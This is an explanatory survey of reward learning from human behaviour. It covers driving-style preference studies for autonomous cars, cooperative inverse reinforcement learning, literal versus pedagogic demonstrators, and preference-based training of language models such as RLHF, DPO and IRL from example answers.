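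In the last experiment, a small language model learned to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to simple tools, such as addition and multiplication. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote dummy calls for the others. The model preferred the correct solution to a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than chance, because it fitted its reward to pooled demonstrations full of dummy calls.

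## Drivers who prefer a different driving style from their own

A learner that makes better deliveries than Sam still optimizes Sam's reward. That is the right aim only if Sam wants the same things from a van when someone else is driving it. Researchers who taught cars from demonstrations usually assumed that people do, so a car should drive as aggressively or cautiously as its user. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption by driving people around in their own style without telling them it was theirs.

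### Fifteen students as drivers and passengers

Fifteen students first drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. In a later session they were passengers while simulated cars performed four tasks from the route: two kinds of lane change on an expressway, a left turn and a right turn. They experienced each task in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one.

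The researchers gave every style a defensiveness score. For lane changes, they measured features such as the distance to the car in front, in metres and in seconds. For turns, they measured speed and, for the left turn, how early the driver braked. They put the features on a common scale, reversed the sign of speeds so that a higher number always meant more caution, and averaged them. A driver one standard deviation more cautious than average in following distance and half a standard deviation less cautious in speed would score 0.25 on those two features. Thirteen of the 15 students scored between the aggressive and the defensive car.

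In a pilot study, some people recognised their own driving by its clumsiness. One remembered stopping too early because the brake was tight. The researchers therefore adjusted the brake and steering and smoothed out some of the sideways wobble on the expressway. They also changed the scenery and the look of the other cars, showed only some of the original tasks, in a new order, and never used the phrase "driving style" with the participants.

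After each task, the students rated all four styles for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. The other six preferred their own on all four tasks, which someone choosing at random among four styles would do only once in 256 times. Many of the students therefore probably liked their own driving, which weakens the evidence that drivers prefer a different style.

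The direction of the difference is better evidence. Overall, the students preferred styles that were significantly more defensive than their own (p = .0121). But the test used about 60 choices from only 15 people, and choices by the same person are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The effect was significant in only two individual tasks, the left turn and a lane change with another car approaching fast from behind. In the other lane change, several students had driven more cautiously than the "defensive" car and still preferred that car to their own style. One said that their own driving left "a lot of room" and that they would probably have left less.

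Depending on the task, between 46% and 67% of the students failed to identify their own driving style, yet between 80% and 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own. The defensiveness of the style they preferred had a correlation of .86 with that of the style they thought was their own, but the correlation between the supposed and actual styles was only .40. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

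### Three explanations for the same gap

Suppose Sam stays 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front when driving, but as a passenger is most comfortable with a gap of 2.5 seconds. Let the reward for a gap of g seconds be

R(g) = −g − d/g

The first term is the time lost by keeping a gap, the second is the fear of a collision, and d is the strength of that fear. The best gap is the square root of d. A learner that sees Sam keep a 1.5-second gap and assumes optimal driving infers that d is 2.25. A passenger who prefers a 2.5-second gap has a d of 6.25. For that passenger, the learner's 1.5-second gap scores −5.7 points and the preferred 2.5-second gap scores −5.

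| Explanation | Sam's d as a driver | Sam's d as a passenger | The learner's estimate of 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam wants something different as a passenger | 2.25 | 6.25 | Right for Sam's driving, wrong for the car |
| Sam believes the gap is already 2.5 seconds | 6.25 | 6.25 | Wrong for both |
| Sam means to keep 2.5 seconds but lets the gap shrink | 6.25 | 6.25 | Wrong for both |

If Sam misjudges the gap or fails to keep it, the demonstration contains a consistent error, which a learner with a suitable model of biased choice could correct. But if Sam wants something different as a passenger than as a driver, there is no error to correct. IRL can then recover Sam's reward as a driver perfectly and still give the car the wrong reward for Sam as a passenger.

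Adding "who is driving" to the list of features would not solve this problem, because Sam is driving in every recording. The recordings therefore provide no evidence of how Sam values a gap as a passenger, just as an optimal demonstrator's trips to B provide no evidence of how A compares with C. Recording Sam driving in a second city would not help either, because it would still show only what Sam wants as a driver. What people want as recipients can differ from what they want as actors in other activities too, as when a reader prefers a text they would not have written.

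### Wanting something else as a passenger

A driver can brake at any moment and knows what the car is about to do, while a passenger has to trust whoever is in control. Basu and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Horswill and McKenna, which found that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control.

A larger survey also supports this explanation. *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (Florida Atlantic University, 2021) asked 352 people about their own speed, following distance, lane changes and overtaking, and then what they would expect of a self-driving car. Most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving, but those who trusted or somewhat trusted the technology wanted a car that drove as they did.

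The survey measured how people think they drive, since nobody observed them on the road. If people wanted the style they believe is their own, their two sets of answers should have matched. Most did not, which is hard to reconcile with the correlation of .86 among the students. The students had few styles to choose from, which may explain the conflict. A student who wanted a slightly more cautious version of what they thought was their own style could not ask for it, and may have named the same car as both the most familiar and the best.

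In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) had fourteen participants drive a simulated highway and then adjust an automated car on a touchscreen until they were happy with it. Their settings produced lower speeds, longer gaps, smoother acceleration and more central lane positions than their own driving. The lower speeds and longer gaps are stronger evidence of preference than the other two differences, which may arise because a computer can hold a lane more steadily than a person whatever the settings.

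If distrust causes the difference, it may shrink as people get used to automated cars. A reward learned from someone's first week as a passenger could then be too cautious a year later.

### Misjudging one's own driving

Many of the students failed to recognise their own driving, but this alone does not explain why they preferred a more defensive style. If Sam wants a 2.5-second gap but mistakes 1.5 seconds for 2.5 both as a driver and as a passenger, a car that keeps a 1.5-second gap will seem perfect to Sam. Sam would prefer a more defensive car only if the misjudgement is specific to driving, or if Sam chooses according to a flattering self-image.

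The correlation of .86 does not show whether people's beliefs about their own style influence their preferences or the other way around. People may look for their own style and like it because it feels familiar. They may also decide which ride they like best and assume that, because it is good, it must be how they drive. In that case, their beliefs about their own style give a learner no information beyond what they prefer.

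*Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023) found better self-knowledge among 42 Mercedes-Benz employees on a real German motorway. Participants rated their own driving from 1 (calm) to 5 (sporty), and their ratings agreed fairly well with their measured speed and following distance. On average they rated themselves 2.62 but thought a passenger would rate them 2.90. They seem to have known that the same driving feels sportier to a passenger, which would give them a reason to want a calmer car even if they judged their own driving accurately.

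Describing one's driving in general may be easier than picking it out of a series of simulated rides. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) secretly recorded people's driving in a simulator and replayed it to them as automated drives. Only 18% clearly recognised their own driving, 59% noticed some overlap and 23% saw no similarity.

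### Driving worse than intended

The replays are also evidence about whether people fall short of their own standards. The participants steered along a winding country road with oncoming trucks while the computer controlled the speed. The 32 who completed the study then rated the comfort of four automated driving styles out of ten.

| Style | Average comfort |
|---|---|
| Passive: gentle in bends, moves away from oncoming trucks | 8.40 |
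| Always in the centre of the lane | 7.92 |
| Exact replay of the participant's own driving | 7.06 |
| Sporty: cuts corners, takes bends faster | 5.80 |

Participants may have preferred the passive style because they like caution. But the replays of their own driving also repeated every late correction they had made in an unfamiliar simulator, while a smooth controller drove the other three styles. Participants may have disliked those corrections rather than their own style.

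A fairer test would copy a person's choices but not their clumsiness. Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) built a system that does this, *MAVERIC*. It learns a driver's preferred speed, following distance and timing of lane changes, and leaves steering and braking to standard controllers. It can also make the copy more aggressive or more cautious while keeping other habits, such as how much time the driver spends in the left lane. The copies matched the drivers' average speed with 94% accuracy and their number of lane changes with 81%.

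When 24 people rode in the different versions on a simulated highway, more than a quarter preferred the cautious version to the copy, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one. Conscientious people tended to rate the cautious version higher, while people who described themselves as fast drivers tended to favour the aggressive one. Participants who thought the car drove more like them tended to rate it as more competent and intelligent, but the correlations were at most .34, compared with .86 in the earlier study.

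These results suggest that clumsiness accounts for part of the dislike of exact replays. It probably doesn't explain the longer gaps that people chose on the touchscreen, or the answers to the survey, in which nobody drove. The results also don't support a simple rule such as "copy the driver, then add caution", because that rule would have made the car worse for the people who wanted it faster.

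### Evidence that people like their own style

Haselberger and colleagues cite four earlier studies in which people preferred their own driving style and two in which they did not, including the one with the 15 students. In two further studies, whether they did depended on age.

The motorway study by Vasile and colleagues offers some evidence that drivers prefer a style like their own. After driving the route themselves, participants travelled it again in a cautious car that they rated as an automated system, although a safety driver sat at the wheel and sometimes took over. On a scale from −3 to 3, the 23 people who drove about as cautiously as the car rated its comfort 2.26 on average, while the 19 who drove more aggressively rated it 1.83. Safety ratings showed no such relationship.

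This is consistent with a preference for one's own style, but everyone in the matched group was a fairly cautious driver in a cautious car. They might have liked the car just as much if they had driven differently themselves. Nobody rode in a car more aggressive than their own driving, so the study could not show whether aggressive drivers would enjoy an aggressive match.

The same study tested whether instructions could close the gap between how people drive and how they want to be driven. Halfway through the manual drive, the researchers asked participants to drive as they would want an automated car to drive. On a scale from 0 (most defensive) to 1 (most aggressive), the average score moved only from 0.38 to 0.36, a difference that could easily be chance. The automated car scored 0.18, and after riding in it, 26 of the 42 participants named its style as their favourite or one of their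 favourites.

Perhaps most of these drivers wanted the car to drive as they do, and liked the cautious car because its style was close enough to their own. Or perhaps they could not demonstrate the style they wanted until they had experienced it as passengers. Basu's doctoral thesis, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (2019), suggests the second possibility, that people can easily show how they drive but may be unable to show how they want to be driven.

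The study of 15 students is not conclusive. Most of them were between 18 and 24, and the simulator did not move, so they could not feel hard braking or a fast turn. Later studies in moving simulators found a similar average preference for caution, so the missing motion probably does not explain the result. But the students were offered only four driving styles, so the study shows only which of those each student liked best. Some people also prefer their own style or a faster one, though the averages obscure this, so a manufacturer still has to find out what each passenger wants.

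### Asking which ride is better

Basu's later work uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. People see two ways of handling the same traffic situation and choose the one they prefer, so they only need to recognise the driving they want. As in T-REX, the learner assumes that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

One comparison contains little information, however. Suppose option B leaves a longer gap than option A and stays closer to the centre of the lane, but is slower. If someone chooses B, the learner can't tell whether they care about the gap or the lane. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, therefore added a second question: which feature mattered most? The probability of naming feature f is

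P(f) = exp(β θ_f |difference in f|) / Σ_i exp(β θ_i |difference in i|)

Here θ_f is the weight of the feature in the person's reward, and β measures how reliably they answer. Suppose that, for this person, the longer gap adds 3 points, the better lane position adds 1 and the lost speed subtracts 2. With β = 1, they choose B 88% of the time, and name the gap 67% of the time, speed 24% and lane position 9%. If they name the gap, the learner has a good reason to raise its weight instead of the weight on lane position.

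The reward had seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and position on the road. Ten students answered 20 questions with the added feature question and 20 without it. The program chose each question to rule out as many candidate rewards as it could. It then planned routes through ten test situations with both learned rewards, and 74% of the time the students chose the route planned with the reward learned using the feature question.

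The extra question may also have made the comparisons easier. In a pilot study, the estimated β for comparisons rose from 1.6 to 5.65 when people were also asked the feature question. For an option that is better by one point, this raises the chance of choosing it from 83% to over 99%. This may be partly because the program picked pairs that differed in only a few features, so that people could say which feature mattered.

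The 74% shows that the richer questions beat plain comparisons. The experiment included no reward learned by IRL from the students' own driving, so it is unknown whether either method would beat one. The students also judged simulated routes in a laboratory, and someone who approves of a short gap on a screen may feel differently about it at motorway speed.

Asking passengers what they prefer is also harder if the answer changes during the journey. In one of Basu's examples, a passenger is happy to let another car merge, becomes frustrated by how it behaves, and then wants to overtake it. Basu models this with two rewards, one for a cooperative mood and one for a competitive mood, and learns both from a series of comparisons in which each scene continues from the last. In a test with ten people, most rated driving based on the learned rewards highly and driving based on altered or random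 rewards poorly. But each person's two rewards differed by only 6% to 12% on average, so the test gave little evidence that passengers switch between distinct moods.

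## Acting well versus showing what one wants

Even someone who wants a machine to do exactly what they do can be a poor demonstrator. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who wants coffee every morning at 8. The person could tell a machine this in one sentence. To demonstrate it, they would have to make their own coffee at 8 for several days in a row, and the machine might still conclude that they want coffee half an hour after getting up.

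*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already made a similar point using the example of making coffee. Someone who makes a cup efficiently doesn't open the cupboard where the spare coffee is kept, or show what to do if the pot has been on the hot plate too long. A good teacher would do both, although neither helps to make the cup. Standard IRL does not account for such teaching, because it assumes that the demonstrator is trying only to complete the task.

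### A game in which only the human knows the reward

Cooperative IRL treats the human and the robot as two players who share a reward function with parameters θ. The human learns θ at the start, while the robot knows only how probable each value is. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and receive the same reward. Neither gets extra reward for teaching or learning, but the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because a robot that knows θ can earn more reward for both.

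The shared reward also fixes a small flaw in giving a robot whatever reward IRL infers. A robot that watches people in the morning will infer a desire for coffee, but it shouldn't want coffee for itself. In the game, the robot always aims for the human to get what the human wants.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a human and a robot who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ points and a staple 1 − θ, and at first the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, and the game ends.

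Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. A human who maximises immediate reward makes two staples. A robot that expects such behaviour concludes only that θ is below 0.5. It then does best to act on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, at which 90 staples are worth much more than 50 of each. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is 0.5, since it expects a human to do this only when the two items are worth the same.

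| The human makes | Human's part | The robot makes | Robot's part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 points, and the pair gains about four. The robot's inference is slightly wrong but leads to the right decision.

More generally, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. One of each is therefore better than two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446, and by symmetry better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. A human who knows how the robot learns should make one of each whenever θ is between these values, whereas a human who ignores the robot would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The robot's best replies stay the same when the human changes strategy, so neither player can do better by changing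 alone.

This proves that the choice that is best for the demonstrator can be the wrong one to show the learner. In the example, however, choosing a more instructive demonstration raises the average total over all values of θ only from 69 to about 69.3 points, because for most preferences the greedy choice already leads the robot to the right decision.

### A tour of the good places

The same researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on a grid. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each tied to a known location on the map. For the first half of each run, a simulated human steered the robot, starting from the middle of the map. The robot inferred the weights by maximum entropy IRL, then started again from a random square and acted alone.

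One simulated human took the path with the highest reward. The other chose the path τ that maximised

reward of τ − η × (distance between the features of τ and the features the robot expects)²

where the expected features are those the robot would predict for a demonstrator with the true reward, and η sets how much the human cares about teaching. This works because the robot infers its reward by matching features. If the human supplies the features that belong to the true reward, the robot will come close to finding it.

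In one example with two good areas, the first human went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where the reward was highest. The second human took a more instructive path that visited both areas. Across 500 random rewards, robots that had seen instructive paths came significantly closer to the best possible reward and inferred the true rewards more accurately.

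The teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderately noisy human. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any path. If it expects perfect behaviour, too many rewards fit each path for the teacher to single one out.

### Why people cannot simply play their part

In these examples the human knows θ exactly and can calculate how the robot will react. Leike and colleagues object that real users can't do either. Designers can program the robot to follow its part of an optimal strategy, but they can't make the human follow the other part. A user who could observe their own reward could also type it in, and would not need the game. People are usually unaware of many of their preferences, and may find it easier to reveal them through choices. Leike and colleagues add that the robot needs a good initial estimate of how probable each reward is, which the designer has to supply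 even if they could not write down the reward itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede part of this objection. They say that programming both players is clearly infeasible, though they think the solutions might help to train people as teachers. The objection is strongest for broad preferences, because in a narrow task someone may know enough to teach without knowing θ. For example, a person who cares about paperclips and staples roughly equally can make one of each without ever thinking of the number 0.49.

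The game is also hard to compute solutions for, though researchers have made this easier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the game is equivalent to a planning problem for a single agent who cannot see θ, which is still hard but easier than a general game with hidden information. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem exponentially easier to solve and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human's best strategy still included teaching. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies the approach to building houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Its assistant uses a neural network to predict the human's actions, and it significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed to finish a building.

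### What people do when someone is learning from them

Whether people teach without anyone calculating the best lesson for them is a question for experiments. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, began with a model of how showing a task differs from doing it. An observer uses Bayesian IRL to infer the probability of each reward R from a path j, assuming that the demonstrator is merely doing the task. Someone who is showing the task then chooses paths according to how well they would inform this observer:

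P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

The larger α is, the more consistently the demonstrator picks the most informative path.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement and has to infer whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking somewhere chooses grass or pavement with equal probability. If it is off limits, they always use the pavement. A robot that sees someone on the grass can therefore be certain that grass is allowed. If it starts with even odds and sees them on the pavement, the probability that grass is allowed falls to one third. So when grass is allowed, a person who wants to show this should walk on it. With α = 1 they do so 75% of the time, and with α = 4 about 99%.

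Ho and colleagues tested the model with two groups of 60 online participants. In the first experiment, people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Half knew where the reward was and earned a bonus for reaching it. The others earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. To reach one of the goals, a person could go right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first also looked like heading for a different goal, so going up first was more informative.

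People changed their route when showing where a goal was, even though reaching the goal already reveals its location. On average, those who were showing took the more informative approach on 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were simply doing the task. The showing group also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted. Ho and colleagues suggest that they were trying to signal a direct line towards it.

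The second experiment used tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe. Everyone earned points for their own route to the goal, but participants in the showing group also received the points that a learner would earn on a different grid after watching them.

| Average behaviour | Doing | Showing |
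|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Visits to coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People who were showing which colours were safe visited the different safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth across the boundary between two of them. These routes were inefficient, but each extra step on an orange tile was further evidence that orange was safe. A standard IRL program, built on the assumption that everyone was simply doing the task, recovered the true rewards better from these routes than from the efficient ones.

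The showing group earned as many points on their own routes as the other group because they lost no points for stepping on safe tiles or taking extra steps. Outside the laboratory, extra steps take time. The researchers also told participants the reward, so the experiment does not answer the objection that people cannot observe their own reward. Drivers on the German motorway had to work out for themselves how they wanted an automated car to drive, and asking them to demonstrate it hardly changed their driving.

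### Mistaking acting for teaching

If people teach when they know a robot is learning, a robot that accounts for this could learn more from each demonstration. Milli and Dragan examine what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching. They call a person "literal" if they simply pursue the reward and "pedagogic" if they choose informative demonstrations. Each robot gets the same label as the kind of person it assumes.

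When someone takes the pavement, the literal robot still assigns a probability of one third to grass being allowed. The pedagogic robot assigns zero, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. That conclusion is far too strong if the person was only on their way to work, but the literal robot's is too weak if the person was teaching.

Milli and Dragan prove which mismatch gives the worse result. In any game where both players receive the same payoff U, with H for the human and R for the robot,

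U(pedagogic H, pedagogic R) ≥ U(pedagogic H, literal R) ≥ U(literal H, literal R) ≥ U(literal H, pedagogic R)

The first and last steps hold because each robot does as well as possible with the kind of person it is designed for. The middle step holds because Milli and Dragan define a pedagogic person as one who does at least as well as a literal person when paired with a literal robot. Mistaking a literal person for a pedagogic one therefore never gives a better result than mistaking a pedagogic person for a literal one.

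Here is an example of how to read this ranking, with invented numbers. Suppose a short cut over the grass gains the robot 3 points if grass is allowed and loses it 1 point if not, and the two cases are equally likely before the robot sees anyone walk. After seeing someone on the pavement, the pedagogic robot stays off the grass, but the literal robot still takes the short cut because a one-third chance of gaining 3 points outweighs a two-thirds chance of losing 1.

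| The person is | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Just acting | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The literal robot has the better worst case, 1.0 against 0.75, and the theorem guarantees that its worst case is never lower than the pedagogic robot's. But a designer usually has to choose a robot before knowing who will use it, and with these numbers the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than a third of its users are teaching. The theorem supports the literal robot as the cautious choice, but it doesn't determine which robot is better for a particular group of people.

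The human data are less favourable to the pedagogic robot. Milli and Dragan gave both robots the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment and counted how often each picked the right reward from eight candidates. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. Unexpectedly, the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were showing the task, although this difference was not significant. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot had done better than the literal one.

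Some people in the showing group may not have been teaching much, since the pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest simply acted, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one at 90%, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified. These results come from one set of small grids, and a better model of teaching might reverse them.

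### When a better prediction gives a worse inference

One possible fix is for the robot to estimate how much each person is teaching. Milli and Dragan tried a model in which people choose some moves as teachers and the rest as literal demonstrators. An even mixture of the two predicted the showing group's moves far better than either pure model, but a robot that used the mixture did not infer the rewards any more accurately.

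They prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inference. Their example has nine observations, which we can imagine as nine walkers. Three are allowed on the grass, and two of them walk on it while one uses the pavement. The other six are not allowed on the grass, and two of them use the pavement while four make a conspicuous detour round the lawn. One model reproduces these frequencies exactly. A second reverses the proportions for the last six, predicting that four use the pavement and two make the detour.

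The observed behaviour is four times as probable under the first model as under the second. But in the first model people are equally likely to be on the pavement under both rules, so a robot that starts with even odds learns nothing from seeing someone there. With the second model, the robot concludes that grass is off limits with probability two thirds, and grass is in fact off limits for two of the three people on the pavement.

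The second model does better only because the robot starts with even odds, although grass is off limits for six out of nine walkers. With the right starting odds, the accurate model would lead to the same two thirds. The example is therefore less paradoxical than it seems, but real robots do start with wrong odds and imperfect models.

### A robot its user can redirect

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) defends the pedagogic robot on the basis of how much control it gives the user. In its example, a human and a robot add blocks to a stack of two. The human places the next block and the robot places the last. The human may want a shape with both new blocks at the side, or a shape with one at the side and one on top.

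Suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability for the first shape. A human who wants that shape puts a block at the side. A literal robot assumes that someone who wanted the second shape would also start at the side half the time, so it raises the probability only to one third and puts the last block on top. If the human starts on top instead, the first shape can no longer be built. The robot therefore completes the second shape whatever the human does, and this happens whenever the initial probability is below one third, however rational the robot believes the human to be.

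The pedagogic robot reasons that a human who wanted the second shape would have put their block on top, because that is the clearer signal. So when the human puts the block at the side, the robot infers that they want the first shape and completes that shape. Giving the clearer signal doesn't hinder the human, since either order builds the second shape equally well. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy whenever every goal has its own signal and no signal hinders progress toward its goal.

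Lazarski and Fisac argue that this makes the robot more responsive to its user even if its model of the user is inaccurate. That is true if the user knows or discovers the convention, but someone who wants the second shape and does not care about the order will start at the side half the time and get the wrong shape. With the 20% starting probability, the literal robot builds the right shape for 80% of people, whether or not they teach. The pedagogic robot succeeds with everyone who follows the convention, but with only 60% of those who don't. It is probably the better choice for a tool that people use every day and learn to steer, but the worse one for a robot that watches strangers. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method with calculations, not with human partners.

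### Working out whether someone is teaching

A robot that could tell whether a person was acting well or showing what they want would not have to make the same assumption about everybody. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that a communicative demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the person means to convey something. A pause, a repetition or an exaggerated movement carries a special meaning only when that understanding exists. The robot therefore has to consider what the person believes about it, as well as what they want.

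*Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) proposes a learner that would estimate how rational its teacher is and how rational the teacher thinks the learner is. It would also express its own confidence so that the teacher could correct a false impression. The proposed tests use a card game, first with simulated teachers whose true characteristics the researchers know, and then with people. Success with simulated teachers would be only a first step, since the pedagogic robot also did well with them but not with real teachers.

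A user could also announce a demonstration, for example by pressing a button first. That would remove only some of the uncertainty, because the literal model still described almost a third of the people in the showing group better, even though they knew they were teaching.

Speech has an advantage over ordinary action because a request is almost always an attempt to communicate. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) presents an assistant that infers a person's goal from their instructions and actions together. The assistant does not count its own actions as evidence. An outside observer who sees it fetch a cup may reasonably conclude that somebody wants coffee, but the assistant fetched the cup on a guess and would only be confirming that guess. Combining instructions with actions helps because instructions are ambiguous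 too. "Coffee at 8" could mean starting the machine at 8 or having the cup on the table by then, and watching one breakfast might settle which.

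## Written demonstrations for language models

People can also show a language model what they want by writing examples for it to learn from, such as good summaries of long posts. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so writing fits the usual IRL framework. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment just adds that token to the text.

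### Copying answers and scoring them

Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning applied to a model that has already learned to predict text. Developers train the model further on prompts paired with answers meant to be good, which raises the probability of each token in the demonstrated answer, given the tokens before it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that this objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a poorly chosen synonym. The objective also pushes the model to give some probability to every demonstration, including the bad ones.

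The alternative is to ask people which of two answers they prefer. A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. Developers fit it to people's choices with the formula that T-REX used for ranked Atari games:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so adding ten points to every summary of one post changes nothing.

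Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn high scores. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model that training started from, π_ref:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned its scores. The best policy under this reward is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

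where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This closely resembles the noisily rational demonstrator. The difference is that when all answers score equally, the model falls back on the habits of π_ref instead of choosing at random.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

People who write long posts on Reddit often add a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues trained some models to imitate these summaries. They then trained some of those models further, using a reward model fitted to about 65,000 human comparisons. Paid labellers compared each model's summaries with the posters' own.

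| Source of the summary | How often labellers preferred it to the poster's |
|---|---|
| Copying, 13 billion parameters | 43% |
| Comparisons, 1.3 billion parameters | 61% |
| Comparisons, 6.7 billion parameters | about 70% |
| The same, corrected for length | about 65% |

A model trained on comparisons beat a copying model ten times its size. Labellers gave the top mark for overall quality to 45% of the summaries from a larger comparison-trained model, 20% of those from a copying model of the same size, and 23% of the posters' own. Training on comparisons therefore produced better summaries than the posters wrote, while copying only roughly matched them.

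The Reddit result shows that writers often fail to produce what other readers prefer, but it gives little evidence about whether their writing matches their own preferences. The labellers were different people from the posters, and they judged how well a summary would inform someone who could read nothing else, whereas a poster writes for people who can read the whole post. In the driving study, by contrast, the same students drove and rated the rides.

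A reference text can be a poor demonstration if it was written for another purpose, as a second dataset shows. Labellers rating summaries of news articles gave the reference summaries an average of 5.54 out of 7, and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. In the 20 cases where the opening sentences scored at least three points higher, the researchers found that 13 references left out a key point and 10 added information that the article did not contain. The references were "highlights" that news sites had written for readers who had already seen the headline, so a model that copies them perfectly will also leave out whatever the headline said.

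The study also does not show that comparisons beat good demonstrations. The labellers spent thousands of hours on comparisons, and the researchers could not afford to have them spend as long writing summaries. The 61% and 43% therefore reflect a contrast between carefully collected judgements and summaries that people outside the study had written quickly for another purpose.

The judgements have their own bias. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). But the researchers had trained the labellers to apply the researchers' own criteria, so this agreement does not show whether ordinary Reddit readers would make the same choices. Differences in length also explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over copying.

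### How training has changed

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) observe in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, by 2025, developers trained nearly all of the most capable models by fitting a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler option that skips the separate reward model. It replaces r in the comparison formula with β log(π/π_ref) and trains the language model directly.

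For mathematics and programming, developers have increasingly replaced the learned score with a program that checks the answer. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) attributes recent advances in reasoning to these verifiable rewards. No such program exists for a literature review or an experimental plan. For such tasks, good examples are often easier to collect than reliable scores, so several groups have returned to IRL.

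### Learning a reward from example answers

The obvious way to get a reward from demonstrations is to train a classifier to distinguish them from the model's own answers and use its output as the score. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, warn that the classifier may learn the wrong differences. If GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and a much smaller model wrote the other answers, the classifier can succeed by detecting GPT-4's characteristic verbs or formatting, and a model trained on that reward would learn to reproduce them.

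They first fine-tune the small model on the demonstrations, then contrast its answers after fine-tuning with its answers before. Both sets come from nearly the same model, so more of the difference between them should reflect what it learned from the demonstrations. As in D-REX, the method extrapolates from the change between worse and better behaviour. If the model also picked up some of GPT-4's habits during fine-tuning, the reward will favour those too.

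Sun and van der Schaar tested the reward on requests for help and on harmful requests, using it to choose the best of many answers from the fine-tuned model. GPT-4 judged the chosen answer better than the fine-tuned model's ordinary answer 93% of the time for help and 68% for harmful requests. A reward trained on human comparisons won slightly more often on help (38% against 32%, with the rest ties) and less often on harmful requests (23% against 42%). These are good results for a method that used no comparisons. But GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so its judgments may partly reflect a bias toward its own style. The other judges, public reward models, were also AI models.

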